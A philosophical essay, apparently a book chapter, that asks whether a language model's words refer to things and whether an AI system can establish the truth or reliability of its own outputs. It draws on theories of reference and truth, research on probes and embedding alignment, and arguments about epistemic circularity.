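The mathematician Max Newman made a related objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that people know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things but not what the things or relations are like. Newman replied that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. For example, someone might claim that some relation connects one of three things to a second, and the second to the third. We can always define such a relation by listing the pairs, such as cat with dog and dog with tree. The claim is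 therefore true of any three objects, and it conveys only that there are at least three. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

Newman's objection also applies to the claim that a language model's internal states have "the same structure as the world". With enough objects and no restriction on which relations count, the claim is true of almost any set of states. It becomes informative once someone names the relation. For example, it would be a discovery if the distances between a model's internal vectors for cities matched the distances between the cities in kilometers.

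### Natural candidates

In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis replied to Putnam by applying to reference the idea of naturalness he had used against Kripke's sceptic. Cats resemble each other in many ways, but nothing unifies a collection of cats in some circumstances and cherries in others. Lewis held that the correct interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between making its speakers' beliefs true and giving their words natural referents, so it can leave some of those beliefs false.

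Putnam had already answered a proposal of this kind, the view that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. He said this is just more theory, because "causes" is another word whose referent we can change along with all the others. The same applies to "natural". If Lewis adds the sentence "Words refer to natural things" to the theory, a rival scheme can make that sentence true too by giving "refer" and "natural" odd referents.

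Lewis replied that reference has to conform to what is in fact natural, whatever anyone's theory says, and that in proposing this he was not adding a sentence to the theory. This seems right. A rope that someone has tied holds a boat to the quay even if the entry about it in the ship's log can be misread. But Putnam's answer still limits what a system can prove by producing more text. A language model could output "My word 'cat' refers to cats", and the sentence would be true under the usual scheme of reference and under all its rivals.

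Naturalness may also be too weak to determine what words refer to on its own. Williams (2005) argues that Lewis's proposal follows from well-motivated ideas but has severe limitations. Lewis expected physics to discover the most natural properties, and being a capital city or a tin of tomatoes is very different from any property in physics. Something else presumably helps to tie "capital city" and "tin of tomatoes" to their referents, and the obvious candidate is the people who use these words.

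### Reference borrowed from people

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the words in a language model's training text already refer to things, and that the model's own words may inherit this reference. In an example they adapt from Putnam, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result, but the ants have said nothing.

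Luke first heard of Peano in a short, mistaken article. His only substantial belief about Peano is false, and it fits Gödel better. When Luke uses the name, he still refers to Peano, because he picked it up from people whose use of it goes back, through other people, to Peano himself. Externalism is the view that reference depends on facts like these, outside the speaker's mind. Speakers also rely on experts to settle what their words refer to, so someone who cannot tell elms from beeches still says something false by calling an elm a beech.

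If this is how reference works, the argument from form leaves out the histories that connect the strings a language model receives to things. These histories matter even if the model has no access to them. Steffen Koch makes a similar case for names, also based on Kripke's account of how speakers pass them on. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer. They think it depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do.

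Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye deny that language models can have such intentions. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they point out that Kripke himself required such an intention. A person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Intentions also settle which meaning an ambiguous word has. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and takes her to mean that. Most people would still say her statement was false, so her intention must have settled what "bat" meant.

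Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in a language model ties its symbols to things, partly because the model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever meaning it has. The vector is the same only at the input. As the model processes a sentence, it combines each token's vector with information from the surrounding tokens, so "bat" ends up with different vectors in a text about caves and a text about baseball. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's more general point does not depend on that detail. They say that any set of vectors is open to endlessly many interpretations, which is Putnam's problem again.

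They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its members had written exactly the same texts as we have, a model trained on them would have the same weights. This shows that the weights alone do not determine what the words mean. It does not show that the words are meaningless, because an externalist can say that they refer to one set of things in our world and another in theirs. It is also hard to see why people who meant such different things would write the same texts. They would need reasons to put the same words in the same order in every recipe, train timetable and weather report.

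Externalists also have trouble with ambiguity. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 that a name an AI system uses refers to the main source of the information the system received under that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if a model had learned "Muhammad" mostly from texts about a famous boxer, then on this view it would be talking about the boxer even when it told another Muhammad his credit score. A natural repair is to let the conversation help determine what the name refers to, but this moves away from the idea that training history alone determines it.

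Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn from chatbots. They explain this by saying that readers treat the output as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it an "ersatz" meaning. That meaning may be enough for checking outputs, since a sentence can be false as its reader understands it.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, by Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé, takes a position between these two. The authors hold that language models do not solve the grounding problem but get around it, by using text that people have already grounded through experience and shared practices. They compare two routes from a person's question to a set of statements about the world. In one, the person consults reliable human-written content. In the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. For a person in situation *h*, the model's answer is sound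 if

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

which means that every statement the reader gets from the model is among those that an ideally well-informed person could have drawn from the content. The authors define a hallucination as a statement that fails this condition. Only people have a further connection, which the authors represent as an arrow leading from the person directly to possible states of the world through experience.

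Under this definition, an output can be false without being a hallucination. If every reliable atlas gave the wrong capital for a country, a model that repeated it would meet the condition, while a model that made up a different answer would be hallucinating even if that answer was right. The condition thus compares a model's output with human content, much as the assistant's subtraction compares the stock record with the till. The theory explains how a model's output can have a meaning, but the output's truth has to come from the experience of the people who wrote the content.

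### Functions and internal models

Other philosophers look for grounding in what training does to the model. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière start from historical theories of function like Millikan's. On this approach, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and the system has the state because carrying that information led to success. They argue that although predicting text seems to give a model's states functions that concern only text, later training on human preferences can add a standard that concerns the world. If raters prefer true answers, training will favor internal states that track facts such as which city is a country's capital, and tracking those facts becomes part of the states' function. On this account, a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

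The account does better than the simpler version, according to which a model that repeats a common error is doing what it should. But the raters can reward truth only where they can recognize it. Where they share a mistake, training favors states that track their beliefs, and it is unclear whether such a state's function is to represent the fact or the belief. This problem would affect the outputs that most need checking.

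Another proposal is that a language model can learn an internal model of the world from text alone. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a small case in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, giving it only lists of moves and no board or rules. Using a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, they could read the state of the board. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions mostly changed to moves legal in the new position.

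So the network had not just memorized lists of moves, and it used what it had learned about the board. This does not show that its internal states refer to a board. Newman's objection applies here, because the states would equally well fit any 64 items with the same relations, whether the players used wooden discs or marks on a screen. The experimenters knew that the moves came from Othello and chose to look for the board. An internal model can explain how a system keeps track of a situation, but a theory of reference still has to explain why it is a model of that situation.

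### How much structure can settle

Newman's objection assumes that any relation counts, and Putnam's argument involves relabeling relations along with objects. Holding even one relation fixed can sharply reduce the number of possible schemes. Suppose that "chases" stands for chasing. Then "Rex chases Tibby" is true only if "Rex" names the dog and "Tibby" names the cat, which leaves the tree for "Old Oak" and rules out all five rival schemes.

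Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist, uses a similar idea in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023) to argue that a system could probably learn what words refer to from raw text. He points out that the statistical patterns in how people use words are similar across languages, because people everywhere write about much the same world. A language model represents words as points in a space, with similarly used words close together. In any language, the word for "cat" will probably be nearer to the word for "dog" than to the word for "Tuesday". If the arrangement of these points is close enough to the arrangement of points that a vision system gives to things, it may be possible to align the two and find which word goes with which thing. The octopus could then match the islanders' words to what it sees.

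Computer scientists had already matched words in different languages by aligning such spaces. An encoder is a network that turns a whole passage into a vector, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Two encoders usually give the same passage vectors that look unrelated. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Cornell University took on the harder task of translating passage embeddings from one encoder to another. Their system, vec2vec, does this without any examples of the same passage in both.

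For each pair of encoders, the researchers took a million short passages for one encoder and a different million for the other. They trained vec2vec to meet several conditions at once:

- A vector translated into the other space and back should end up near where it started.
- Passages that were similar before translation should be about equally similar afterwards.
- A second network, trained to tell translated vectors from real ones, should fail to do so.

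They then translated new vectors and checked whether each was closer to the vector for the same passage than to any of 8,191 others. Random guessing would succeed about once in 8,192 tries. For encoders built on different underlying networks, vec2vec succeeded between 82% and 100% of the time. Using the original vectors without translation almost never succeeded. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns embeddings with linear transformations, a much simpler kind of map.

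These results are strong evidence that structure can identify particular items. If only the number of vectors mattered, every pairing would be equally good. Jha and colleagues take the results to support a version of the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", the conjecture that neural networks converge on a common way of representing things. They also recovered some information, such as names and lunch orders, from the translated vectors of private emails.

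However, the method requires that both encoders process text in a known language and that the researchers can feed their own sentences to one of them. In the main tests, both sets of passages came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. Training was unstable, so the team kept the best of several runs. For one pair of encoders, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% when one side's sample was reduced to 50,000 vectors, and to 1% when it was reduced to 10,000. On medical records, success rates for encoders with different underlying networks ranged from 1% to 60%. Translation to and from CLIP, an encoder trained on both images and text, succeeded between 0% and 72% of the time, and those tests also used only text passages.

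In Harnad's terms, vec2vec translates one Chinese dictionary into another that somebody can already read. The researchers know what the vectors in the second space stand for because they can enter English sentences and see which vectors come out. Søgaard's argument requires one of the two spaces to come from perception. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2024), he and three colleagues compared the spaces of language models with those of vision models and found that they partly converge. But they used known pairs of words and images to fit the map between the two kinds of space.

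Alignment also assumes that distance means the same thing in both spaces, so that closeness between words reflects likeness between things rather than an artificial relation of the sort that Newman and Putnam allowed. This assumption is reasonable, and Lewis's preference for natural relations would support it, but the match between two spaces cannot prove it. Structure also separates some words better than others. People use "elm" and "beech" so similarly that swapping them would hardly change the arrangement. A system that relied on structure alone could easily confuse them, while Luke's kind of connection to a community would distinguish them.

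Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject Søgaard's conclusion on the more basic ground that having the right structure does not make something a representation. The same table of values can describe the logical word "and" or an electrical circuit. Their objection is a good one against the view that meaning is only structure, but it has less force against the more modest view that people's use of words connects a language to the world and that the structure of their texts preserves much of that connection.

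### Reference without truth

The theories disagree about what ties a model's words to things, but without such a tie, whether it comes from the model or from a reader, an output can't be true or false. If "Peano" in a model's output refers to nothing, then "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" makes no claim that anyone could check against the history of mathematics.

If the name does refer to Peano, the sentence is false. Mandelkern and Linzen rely on this, since Luke is mistaken about Peano only because his word refers to him. A theory on which "Peano" referred to whoever proved the theorem would make the sentence true, but only by changing its subject to Gödel. A sentence can also be false when a system has learned its words from direct contact. The shop assistant has handled hundreds of tins and knows exactly what the word stands for, but the stock record is still wrong.

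## Truth as agreement with the facts, and its rivals

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a meaningful sentence to be true. To compare their theories, suppose a city's traffic system answers drivers' questions about a lifting bridge. At 9:00 one morning, it outputs "The bridge is open." Drivers call the bridge open when cars can cross. The system's stored data include a timetable with no lift before noon and a message from the bridge keeper, sent at 8:40, that traffic is moving. At 8:50 a truck hit a barrier and the police stopped all traffic, but the system has no record of this.

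The output agrees with everything the system has stored, but cars cannot cross. If the truck had missed the barrier, cars would have been crossing, but the stored data and the output would have been the same. We can ask what would make the output true and how anyone could tell whether it is. Bertrand Russell insisted on keeping these questions apart in *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter of a 1912 book, because confusing them leads to an answer that doesn't fit either question.

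### Agreement with the facts

Aristotle wrote that people speak truly when they say that what is, is, or that what is not, is not, and falsely when they say the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* treats this as a minimal version of the theory because it does not specify what in reality makes a statement true. Early in the 20th century, Russell and G. E. Moore proposed that a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact, and false if there is no such fact.

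Russell concluded that examining a belief by itself cannot reveal whether it is true. His example was the execution of Charles I in 1649. The belief that the king died on the scaffold is true because of that event, which also makes the belief that he died in bed false, however vivid it is and however carefully someone arrived at it.

The theory has to explain how anyone can believe something false. Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, but she does not, so his belief cannot be a relation to her love for Cassio, which does not exist. Russell's solution was that the belief relates Othello to three separate items: Desdemona, loving and Cassio, in that order. The belief is true if the three also form a fact without Othello. Similarly, the traffic system's output combines the bridge with the property of being open. The output would be true if the bridge were open at nine o'clock, and that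 fact would not include the system's own states.

Russell allowed some exceptions. People can sometimes make a belief about the future true, for instance by catching the train they expect to catch. In *The Analysis of Mind*, he also made an exception for beliefs about one's own mind. A traffic system that controlled the barriers could similarly help make "The bridge will be open at ten" true. It could also check the output "My log contains a message from 8:40" by searching its log, because that output is about the log.

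Ludwig Wittgenstein's early *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) contains a closely related argument. He held that a thought or statement is a kind of picture, whose elements stand for objects and whose arrangement represents how those objects are arranged. What a picture represents is its sense, which is the same whether the picture is true or false. A map that marks the bridge as passable is the same map before and after the accident. Wittgenstein therefore concluded, in remarks 2.223 to 2.225, that we have to compare a picture with reality to discover whether it is true, and that "there is no picture which is a priori true", meaning that none is true regardless of how things are. He added that we could know a thought to be true a priori only if we could recognize its truth from the thought itself, without comparing it with anything. He did not count the statements of logic and mathematics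 as pictures, so these remarks do not apply to them.

The correspondence theory has its own difficulties. If "There is no truck on the bridge" is true, it is hard to say which fact it corresponds to. Russell reluctantly accepted negative facts. David Armstrong instead proposed adding one fact, that the positive facts are all the facts there are. W. V. Quine thought philosophers had invented facts to give true sentences something to correspond to. In a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 50.8% accepted or leaned toward the correspondence theory. An argument about AI systems that depended on the theory would start from a premise that nearly half of the philosophers surveyed did not favor.

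### Tarski's schema

The logician Alfred Tarski found phrases like "agreement with reality" too imprecise. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, asked instead what any acceptable definition of truth would have to imply. His example was:

"Snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white.

This looks empty, but the two halves are about different things. The quotation marks on the left make a name for a sentence, and the words on the right are about snow. The general schema is

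X is true if, and only if, p

where a sentence replaces *p* and a name of that sentence replaces X. Tarski called a definition of truth for a language adequate if it implies every such equivalence for the sentences of that language. Each equivalence is only a partial definition, since it explains the truth of a single sentence. The definition has to be for a particular language because the same string of words can be true in one and false in another. Among ship pilots, for example, "The bridge is open" might mean that the deck is up and ships can pass. In their usage it would be true when cars cannot cross.

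Tarski's general definition starts with simple sentences. A simple sentence is true if the object its name refers to satisfies its predicate, as snow satisfies "x is white". Rules for words such as "not" and "or" then extend the definition to longer sentences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains, Tarski concluded that anyone defining truth for a language must use a stronger language to define it.

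The schema does not explain why "snow" refers to snow, which is the problem of grounding. It also does not show whether snow is white or how to find out. The traffic system could output "'The bridge is open' is true if, and only if, the bridge is open" every morning and always be right without providing any information about the bridge. The schema does not settle what truth is, either. Philosophers still dispute whether Tarski's definition is a version of the correspondence theory, and many of that theory's opponents accept his equivalences.

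### Comparing a judgment with its object

Wittgenstein's advice to compare the picture with reality faces an old objection. Immanuel Kant discussed it in his logic lectures, and Gottlob Jäsche included it in the handbook he compiled from them, published in 1800. Vanzo, in *Kant, Skepticism, and the Comparison Argument*, reconstructs it in steps, which come to this:

1. Truth is the agreement of a judgment with its object.
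2. To establish whether a judgment agrees with its object, I have to compare the two.
3. But I can bring the object into the comparison only by making another judgment about it, so I never compare a judgment with the object itself.
4. Therefore I cannot establish which judgments are true.

The handbook compares this to a court case in which someone calls a witness nobody knows, who tries to establish his credibility by vouching for the person who called him. They support each other, but the court has no reason to trust either.

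Suppose an inspector walks to the river at nine o'clock, sees the police turning cars away and phones in a report. Anyone who checks the system's output against the report compares one sentence with another. If Kant's objection is sound, all checking is like this, and the argument that an AI system only compares symbols with symbols applies to people too.

Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from the objection. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus accepted that we cannot tell true judgments from false ones. Hilary Putnam rejected the correspondence theory because it seemed to lead to that conclusion. George Berkeley held that the objects of our judgments are not independent of our minds, so we do have access to them.

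Vanzo counts at least eleven sentences in Kant's works and lectures from 1781 onward that endorse the definition of truth as agreement, though scholars have often read Kant as rejecting it. On Vanzo's reading, Kant rejected the claim that comparison is impossible. When something stimulates our senses, we form some judgments involuntarily, and we may rely on them if they also fit the general laws of experience, such as the law that every change has a cause. A dream of an open bridge would fail this test because it does not connect with the rest of what happens. Vanzo thinks this reply depends on Kant's idealism, on which objects in space and time depend at least partly on how our minds represent them.

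Other replies do not require idealism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the objection assumes people can discover whether a belief is true only by checking for whatever truth consists in. By the same reasoning, nobody could have known that the Nile contained water before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, yet people recognized water by its look and taste. Similarly, the inspector can look at the bridge and find out that it is closed, without comparing a belief with a fact.

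The inspector could still be mistaken, so this does not answer a determined sceptic. But the inspector's report differs from the system's log, even if both consist of sentences. If cars had been crossing at nine o'clock, the inspector would have reported it, whereas the log would have been the same either way. An external check requires only this kind of dependence on the fact, so nobody has to step outside all of their judgments to make one.

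### Reasons and causes

Davidson developed a modern relative of Kant's objection, claiming that only another belief can be a reason for holding a belief (discussed in Constantinescu, *Davidson's Coherentism*). Seeing the police turn cars away causes the inspector to believe that the bridge is closed. But on Davidson's view, the sensation is not a reason for the belief, because it is not something the inspector accepts as true. Critics reply that an experience can both cause and support a belief, because two things can be related in more than one way.

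If Davidson is right, the inspector's reasons are all beliefs, much as the traffic system's grounds for its output are all stored sentences. Davidson did not think this cuts people off from the world, because he held that beliefs are largely about the things that cause them. He concluded that most of a person's beliefs must be true, and that coherence with the rest is a good sign that a belief is true. Brons (2016), in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*, argues that this is better understood as a theory of when beliefs are justified than of what makes them true.

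Even if Davidson's argument extends to machines, it would show only that most of a system's stored sentences must be true, so any particular sentence, including this output, could still be false. Moving traffic caused the keeper's message at 8:40, and most of the log may be accurate for similar reasons. But nothing that happened at the bridge after 8:50 has affected the log.

### Truth as coherence

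Otto Neurath and Carl Hempel, philosophers associated with the logical positivists, went further than Davidson and argued that truth itself is coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, a coherence theorist holds that a statement is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of statements. Coherence has to be more than consistency, because two statements that cannot both be true can each be consistent with the same set. For example, the timetable lists only planned lifts, so "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is closed" are each consistent with it. Coherence theorists therefore usually require that the set imply the statement, or that the statement and the set help to explain each other.

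Neurath and Hempel reasoned that people cannot get outside their beliefs to compare them with the facts, so people can only know whether a statement coheres with their beliefs. Even if this is right, it does not follow that truth is coherence, because a statement may correspond to a fact without anyone being able to know that it does.

Brand Blanshard gave a different argument in 1939. He said that coherence is the test of truth. If truth were agreement with objective facts, coherence would not be a test of it, because a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might not match those facts. He concluded that truth must be coherence. Nicholas Rescher replied that this argument works only if the test is infallible. A fuel gauge is a good test of how much fuel is in a tank, but it can stick, and having fuel does not consist in what the gauge shows. Russell had made a similar distinction in 1912, when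 he called coherence an important test of truth but not its meaning.

Even if the coherence theory is correct, its verdict on the traffic system depends on the set of statements.

| Set of statements | Verdict on "The bridge is open" at nine o'clock | Could the system's own states settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system's stored data | True, since the timetable and the keeper's message support it | Yes |
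| What people actually believe | False, since the police and the waiting drivers believe that it is closed | No |
| What people would believe at the end of inquiry | False, if evidence of the closure survives | No |
| What an all-knowing being would believe | False | No |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of the theory that use the last three sets. Under these, the system would need information about beliefs outside its own data. So a coherence theorist can reject the argument about internal checks only by taking the system's own data as the set.

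That choice is hard to defend. Russell pointed out that a novelist with enough imagination might invent a past that fits everything we know but differs from the real one. If a statement only had to fit into a consistent set to be true, the invented past would be true. Coherence theorists usually answer that people must believe the set, and nobody believes the novel. Someone who takes the set to be whatever a system has stored can't give this answer. A system could store a detailed and consistent description of an imaginary city where the bridge never closes, and "The bridge is open" would then always be true. Two systems with different logs could also contradict each other about the same bridge and both be right.

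A related objection by Colin McGinn combines the coherence theory with Tarski's schema. The theory makes "The bridge is open" true exactly when it coheres with the log, and the schema makes it true exactly when the bridge is open, so the bridge is open exactly when the sentence coheres with the log. An engineer could then apparently reopen a closed bridge by editing the log. Coherence theorists dispute McGinn's reading of the schema, but they would still have to call the output true if it cohered with the log while the bridge was closed.

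Beatrice Fazi argues that a language model combines what it has learned into a self-contained model of "a world", without referring to ours. This is a claim about how a model represents things, not a theory of truth, so it does not by itself support using the system's own set. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, draws on Davidson to question whether the idea of a separate world for the machine makes sense, and suggests that a model's words concern the same world that people talk about. The driver certainly understands the answer this way, since the question was about the bridge over the river and a true statement about some other bridge would be of no use.

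### Truth as usefulness

The American philosopher William James agreed with the dictionaries that truth is agreement with reality, but like other pragmatists he wanted to know what that agreement means in practice. Textbooks often reduce the pragmatist view to the claim that a statement is true if it is useful to believe, and *The Myth of the Coherence Theory of Truth* repeats this summary. On that view, the traffic system's output is true if drivers who rely on it do well. The system's states cannot guarantee that they will, because a driver who reaches the river will have to turn back.

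How we measure usefulness matters. A driver who has to turn back might avoid a crash on the far bank, so the output would have been useful although the bridge was closed. If the developers ask drivers to rate each answer as soon as they receive it, "The bridge is open" may get high marks at one minute past nine. A pragmatist can avoid some of these results by considering how well a belief works in the long run and for people in general.

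In 1981 Putnam proposed that "truth is an idealization of rational acceptability", as Brons quotes him. Roughly, a statement is true if people would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions. For a statement about whether cars can cross a bridge, those conditions would surely include having someone there to look. This account connects truth with how people recognize it more closely than Russell's did, but the system's log still doesn't determine whether the statement is true.

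### How little the argument needs

Deflationists think there is no deep property of truth for philosophers to find, and that Tarski's equivalences contain all there is to say about truth. To call "The bridge is open" true is just to say that the bridge is open, and "corresponds to the fact that" adds nothing. The word "true" is still convenient when we cannot repeat every statement we mean, as in "Everything the system told drivers yesterday was true." Correspondence theorists object that a list of equivalences is not a general account of truth, and deflationists reply that truth does not need one.

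Under deflationism, a system still has to get the facts right, even though truth is not a relation to them. If calling the output true is the same as saying that the bridge is open, then to establish that the output is true, someone has to establish that the bridge is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deflationists typically believe in a world independent of our minds.

The argument against internal checks therefore doesn't have to assume that truth is correspondence with the facts. The only principle about truth it uses is Tarski's equivalence, which correspondence theorists and deflationists both accept: "The bridge is open" is true if and only if the bridge is open. The argument also assumes that the system could have been in the same state whether the bridge was open or closed. That is a claim about trucks, barriers and computers, not about the nature of truth,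 and the accident at 8:50 is the evidence for it. An opponent would do better to dispute that claim, for instance by installing a camera at the bridge, than to propose another theory of truth.

### Questions about the world and questions about a text

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) compares three prompts. A language model will probably complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". It will say that after the destruction of the ring, Frodo Baggins returned to "the Shire", and follow "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". The answer about Armstrong is true because of what happened in the real world. Frodo is a character in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels, so where he went depends on what Tolkien wrote. For the nursery rhyme, the only relevant fact is that the rhyme contains those words.

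The model predicts the next words in the same way in all three cases. Shanahan argues that the model on its own has no access to an external reality against which to measure its words. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects a reductionist reading of his earlier paper and explains that the bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. A system that also consults outside sources may therefore have access to things the bare model lacks.

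A check of stored data can settle a question about Frodo but not one about Armstrong. A system that stores the complete text of *The Lord of the Rings* can compare its answer about Frodo's return with the passage that decides the matter. If the copy is accurate, no further fact about Frodo could make a matching answer wrong, though the system cannot tell from the copy alone whether a chapter is missing. A complete and accurate archive of the newspapers of 1969 would be excellent evidence about Armstrong, but the newspapers could all have been wrong about who walked on the Moon.

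Even for questions about Frodo, a language model on its own is in a weaker position than a system that can search the book, because it has only its weights. It can also be hard to tell from a question's wording whether it is about a text or the world. At nine o'clock the traffic system could have searched its log and correctly answered, "According to the keeper's 8:40 message, traffic is moving," but the driver wanted to know whether cars could cross the bridge.

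## Whether a system can vouch for its own reliability

A driver who knew that a traffic system had been right 99 times out of 100 would have good reason to believe its next answer without checking it. So if a system cannot establish that a particular output is true, establishing that its outputs are usually true might be almost as useful. But its evidence would consist of its own outputs. Philosophers use the term "epistemic circularity" for relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable.

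### The fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave the standard example in 2000. Roxanne drives a car with an accurate fuel gauge. She believes whatever it indicates, but she knows nothing about its reliability. One day the needle points to "full", and she forms two beliefs, that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full. She combines them and concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion. She does the same the next day, when it reads "half full", and on many days after that. After a long series of successes with no failures, she infers that the gauge is accurate.

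Each step looks acceptable, but Roxanne never compared the gauge with the tank. Her belief about the tank always came from the gauge, so it was bound to match the reading. Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping and thought it obvious that nobody could learn anything about a gauge this way.

Probability theory explains why. Evidence favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. Roxanne's method produces a match every time if the gauge is accurate, and it also produces a match every time if the needle is jammed. After *n* matches, therefore:

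odds that the gauge is accurate = original odds × (1 / 1)ⁿ

If she started out 60% confident in the gauge, she should still be 60% confident after a thousand matches. Suppose she instead checks the gauge against a dipstick, which would agree with an accurate gauge 95% of the time and a faulty one 30% of the time. Three matches would then multiply the odds that the gauge is accurate by (0.95 / 0.30)³, or about 32, raising her confidence from 50% to 97%.

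The gauge's readings can sometimes be evidence about the gauge itself. If the needle still pointed to "full" after 300 miles without a stop for fuel, Roxanne would know that something was wrong. A traffic system that outputs both "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is closed" for the same moment has made a mistake, whatever the state of the bridge. An internal check can therefore reveal some errors. Passing such a check is weaker evidence of reliability than failing it is of error, because a gauge that always reads a quarter of a tank too high will also fall steadily as the car uses fuel.

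### A source without a certificate

William Alston's 1986 article "Epistemic Circularity" gave the problem its name and dealt with human perception. Someone might argue that perception is reliable because it has given people true beliefs on countless occasions. But people found out that those beliefs were true by looking again or by using another sense. Alston pointed out that anyone who gives this argument must already trust perception in practice to accept its premises. The argument is circular in that sense, but not logically circular, since its conclusion is not among its premises.

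Alston concluded that if perception is in fact reliable, and if reliability is what justifies a belief, then an argument that uses perception to check its own track record has justified premises and can justify its conclusion. But the argument cannot settle a real doubt, because a fortune-teller who uses a crystal ball to check the ball's earlier forecasts will also find a perfect record. The argument can justify its conclusion only if the source is reliable, and the person making it cannot tell from the argument whether their source is reliable.

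Stewart Cohen traced the problem to what he called basic knowledge, which people get from a source before they know the source is reliable. In his 2002 example, a father is about to buy a red table when his son asks whether it might be a white table under red lights. The father replies that it looks red, so it is red, so it is not white under red lights. Cohen thought knowledge could not be this easy to get. Yet if people had to know a source was reliable before learning anything from it, they could never begin, because they would first have to learn of its reliability from another source. He suggested that people might come to know about things and about the reliability of their sources together, once their beliefs form a large enough system.

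Reliabilists deny that a source needs any such support. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. On this view Roxanne knows that the tank is full because her gauge is accurate, even if she could not defend the gauge to anyone. Vogel meant his example as an objection to this theory. Reading the gauge, looking at the needle, combining two beliefs and generalizing from many cases are all reliable processes, so the theory seems to imply that Roxanne ends up knowing that the gauge is accurate. Some reliabilists, including James Van Cleve, accept this because they think the only alternative is scepticism. A reply that concedes less is that a method supports a conclusion only if it could have counted against that conclusion, and Roxanne's method could never have shown that the gauge was inaccurate.

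Reliabilism, when applied to machines, counts against the claim that a symbol system cannot know its outputs are true. If the traffic system is reliable enough, perhaps it does know, or at least its users do. But the theory does not help a driver choose between a reliable navigation app and an unreliable one if each reports that it has checked its own answers and found them all correct. Since the reports are the same, the driver needs other evidence that would differ between the two apps.

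### Are people in the same position?

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid observed in 1785 that it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. He thought it equally absurd to prove by reasoning that human reason can be trusted, since the proof would use the faculty in question. Memory has the same problem, because anyone who checks one memory against another has to remember the first while examining the second.

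People can check their faculties against each other, as when someone touches a stick that looks bent in water and feels that it is straight. But any argument that all their faculties are reliable must use at least one of them. This resembles Kant's objection that people can compare a judgment only with another judgment. So if "establish" means proving reliability without relying on anything in doubt, people cannot establish their own reliability either, and it would be unfair to treat this as a defect specific to machines.

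But Alston distinguished perception from the crystal ball because perception could have failed by its own standards. People use their senses to make predictions, and if those senses were badly unreliable, people would probably observe many of the predictions failing. By studying eyes and ears, people have also discovered when these organs mislead them. Passing these tests would not convince a determined sceptic, but a jammed gauge could not have passed them.

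Most checks don't require proof that human faculties are reliable. Roxanne can check her fuel gauge with a dipstick, and a passenger who trusts her eyesight can accept the result. An AI system is more like the gauge than like human perception as a whole, because people have other ways of finding out about most of the things it describes. They can discover that it is unreliable without first solving Reid's problem of how to show that human faculties are reliable.

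### What a theory can prove about itself

Mathematicians have exact results about one kind of self-examination, that of formal theories, and writers on AI often cite them. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check whether any string of symbols is a proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers with addition and multiplication, is an example.

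In 1931, Kurt Gödel introduced a code that lets us use a theory about numbers to reason about the theory's own sentences. The code assigns every sentence a number, so facts about sentences become facts about numbers. Gödel's method also allows self-reference. For any property the theory can express, there is a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property.

Alfred Tarski showed that no language with ordinary two-valued logic and enough arithmetic contains a formula that applies to all of that language's true sentences and no others. Suppose there were such a formula, True. Then we could construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not True". But if the formula works, L is True exactly when L holds, so L would hold exactly when it does not, which is impossible. The theorem rules out defining truth for all the sentences of a language within that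 language. A richer language can still define truth for a poorer one, and a program can still sort correct sums from incorrect ones.

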